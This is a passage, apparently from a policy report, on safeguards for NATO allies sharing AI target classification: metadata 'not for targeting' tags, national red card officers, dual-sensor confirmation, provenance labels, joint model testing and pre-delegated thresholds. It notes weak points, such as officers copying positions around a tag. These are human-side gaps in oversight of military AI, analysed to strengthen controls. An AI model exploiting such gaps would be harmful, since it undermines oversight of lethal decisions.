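| Limits on pre-delegation | Action | Slower response to a real attack | Exist for air defence; proposed for shared autonomous systems |

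#### Caveats enforced in software

Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the head of AI in NATO's Maven task force, told SIGNAL Media that a state can mark an image "not for targeting". A tag in the image's metadata then keeps it out of the software that staff use to prepare targets. Previously, NATO relied on people to remember such restrictions. Lubecke said the protections stay with the data as it moves between NATO's systems.

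This safeguard suits the escalation route because the host state could share its video for warning but not for strikes. Checking the tag adds almost no delay. But the tag restricts use of the file better than it restricts use of what people learn from it. An officer could see the column on a warning display, write down its position and enter it into a national targeting system. NATO has not said publicly whether a classifier's label inherits the tag of the image it came from, or whether anyone has tried to get around the restriction.

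The tag could even make a mistaken strike more likely. Suppose the wrong label came from the border state's own camera, while the host state's sharper video shows the folded bridges. If the host state has marked its video "not for targeting", the officers preparing the strike may never see it. A better rule would let staff use a tagged image to challenge a target but not to justify one.

#### National officers who can refuse a target

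States that join a coalition air campaign often send an officer to its headquarters, known as a red card holder, who can refuse targets for their own forces. In the Kosovo campaign of 1999, NATO governments reviewed sensitive targets, and France opposed strikes on the bridges in Belgrade. President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges that survived. These reviews did not cover the American B-2 mission that hit the Chinese embassy.

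A refusal just after the bombing ended may have been more important. Russian troops reached Pristina airport before NATO did, and General Wesley Clark, the alliance's American commander, wanted to block the runway to stop them flying in reinforcements. Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British commander on the ground, refused and told Clark he would not start a third world war for him. The British government supported Jackson. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria kept Russian transport aircraft out of their airspace, and NATO and Russia negotiated. Nobody knows whether blocking the runway would have led to fighting. Jackson had time to call London and could see the situation for himself.

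Australian pilots in the 2003 invasion of Iraq also checked targets by sight, and reportedly broke off dozens of attacks because what they saw did not match their briefing. In June 2015, by contrast, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands could have refused the target, but an officer with a red card has little basis for using it without independent evidence. A Dutch inquiry found in 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American information.

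The red card holder also needs time to check each target. At 1,500 targets a day, five-minute checks would occupy about 16 officers working eight-hour shifts. A red card also usually covers only a state's own forces and bases. The host state could refuse the use of its drones or airfield, but it could not veto rockets that the border state fired from its own soil.

#### Two physically different sensors

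American missile-warning staff look for confirmation from both infrared satellites and radar, because a single cause is less likely to produce a false warning in both than in one. In 1960 the moon triggered a false alarm on the radar at Thule, but an infrared sensor would not have registered it as a rocket engine.

The drawback is that the allies will miss more real threats. Suppose a camera recognises 90 per cent of real rocket launchers and a radar recognises 80 per cent. If their misses are independent, both recognise

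0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

or 72 per cent. A commander who waits for both will fail to confirm 28 per cent of real launchers, compared with 10 per cent if he trusts the camera alone. An enemy could also prevent confirmation by jamming one sensor, and a missile with a three-minute flight may land before the second report arrives.

Allies could reduce this problem by requiring more confirmation for more serious responses. A warning from one sensor could be enough to send troops to their shelters, while a strike across the frontier would require warnings from two. The second sensor must also be able to distinguish between the possible explanations for the first warning. A radar that shows only that forty heavy vehicles are present can't confirm that they are rocket launchers, even if it appears to, because it would give the same result for bridging trucks.

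#### Provenance and confidence labels

NATO's existing labels control who may read a report. A provenance label would also record which sensor made the observation, when, and which model interpreted it. Wentling reported Major General Lynch's questions about models, training data and confidence thresholds, which also suggest that this kind of information is missing.

Allies that want to protect their sources could give each observation a random number. If four reports carried the same number, the software could show the commander that they came from one observation without revealing whose drone made it. If a commander's own alarm came back to him through an ally, the repeated number would identify it within seconds, as long as no ally had removed the number when writing a summary.

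A confidence score helps only if it matches how often the classifier is right. If a classifier gives a thousand vehicles a score of 0.72, about 720 of them should be correctly classified. A model that meets this standard in summer may fail to meet it in snow, so the label should also describe the test conditions.

After a mistaken strike, good records could also give the other allies evidence that the border state had fired in error, and perhaps a reason to stay out of the conflict. The adversary might be harder to convince, because it could suspect that the records were forged.

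#### Joint testing

Each ally could test every new version of the shared model on a private set of images before anyone used it. The developers could not have trained the model on those images, so a good result would be stronger evidence that the model is accurate. But it is difficult to test the model on rare equipment, because the test requires many images. If a model has an error rate p, the chance that it gets all n independent images right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below a given p, the allies need this chance to be no more than 0.05, which requires about 3/p images without a mistake.

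Confirming an error rate as low as 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test images. If the allies have only 30 night-time images of bridging trucks and the model gets them all right, its true error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Pooling test images would help, though each ally would have to reveal more about its sensors.

The allies could also test people, by inserting wrong labels into an exercise without warning and counting how many headquarters rejected them. This would measure how readily people accept wrong labels, which testing the software alone cannot do. NATO has used MSS NATO in exercises but has published no such results. Thorough testing would delay updates, and because the United States emphasizes speed, the allies could disagree over the delays.

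#### Limits on authority given in advance

In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making its members' machines work together but has not settled whose rules apply when they do. Two allies might operate the same autonomous kill chain with different thresholds for allowing a lethal action. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in a form that software can read before the allies field the system.

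Suppose the border state allows a strike when the classifier's score reaches 0.7, the host state requires 0.9, and the trucks score 0.72. If the system applies the weapon owner's threshold, the border state may fire. If it applies the strictest threshold, nobody may fire, but one cautious member could then block the defence of all the others. The allies could apply the strictest threshold to strikes outside their territory and the owner's threshold to air defence at home.

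Pressure to act quickly may work against such limits. Kunertova recommends more pre-delegation for crises that leave little time. SIGNAL Media quotes Lubecke as saying that machines must communicate directly with each other and "the human can only get involved when they have to". Even if the allies agreed on strict limits, the border state could disconnect its launchers from the shared system and fire them on national orders.
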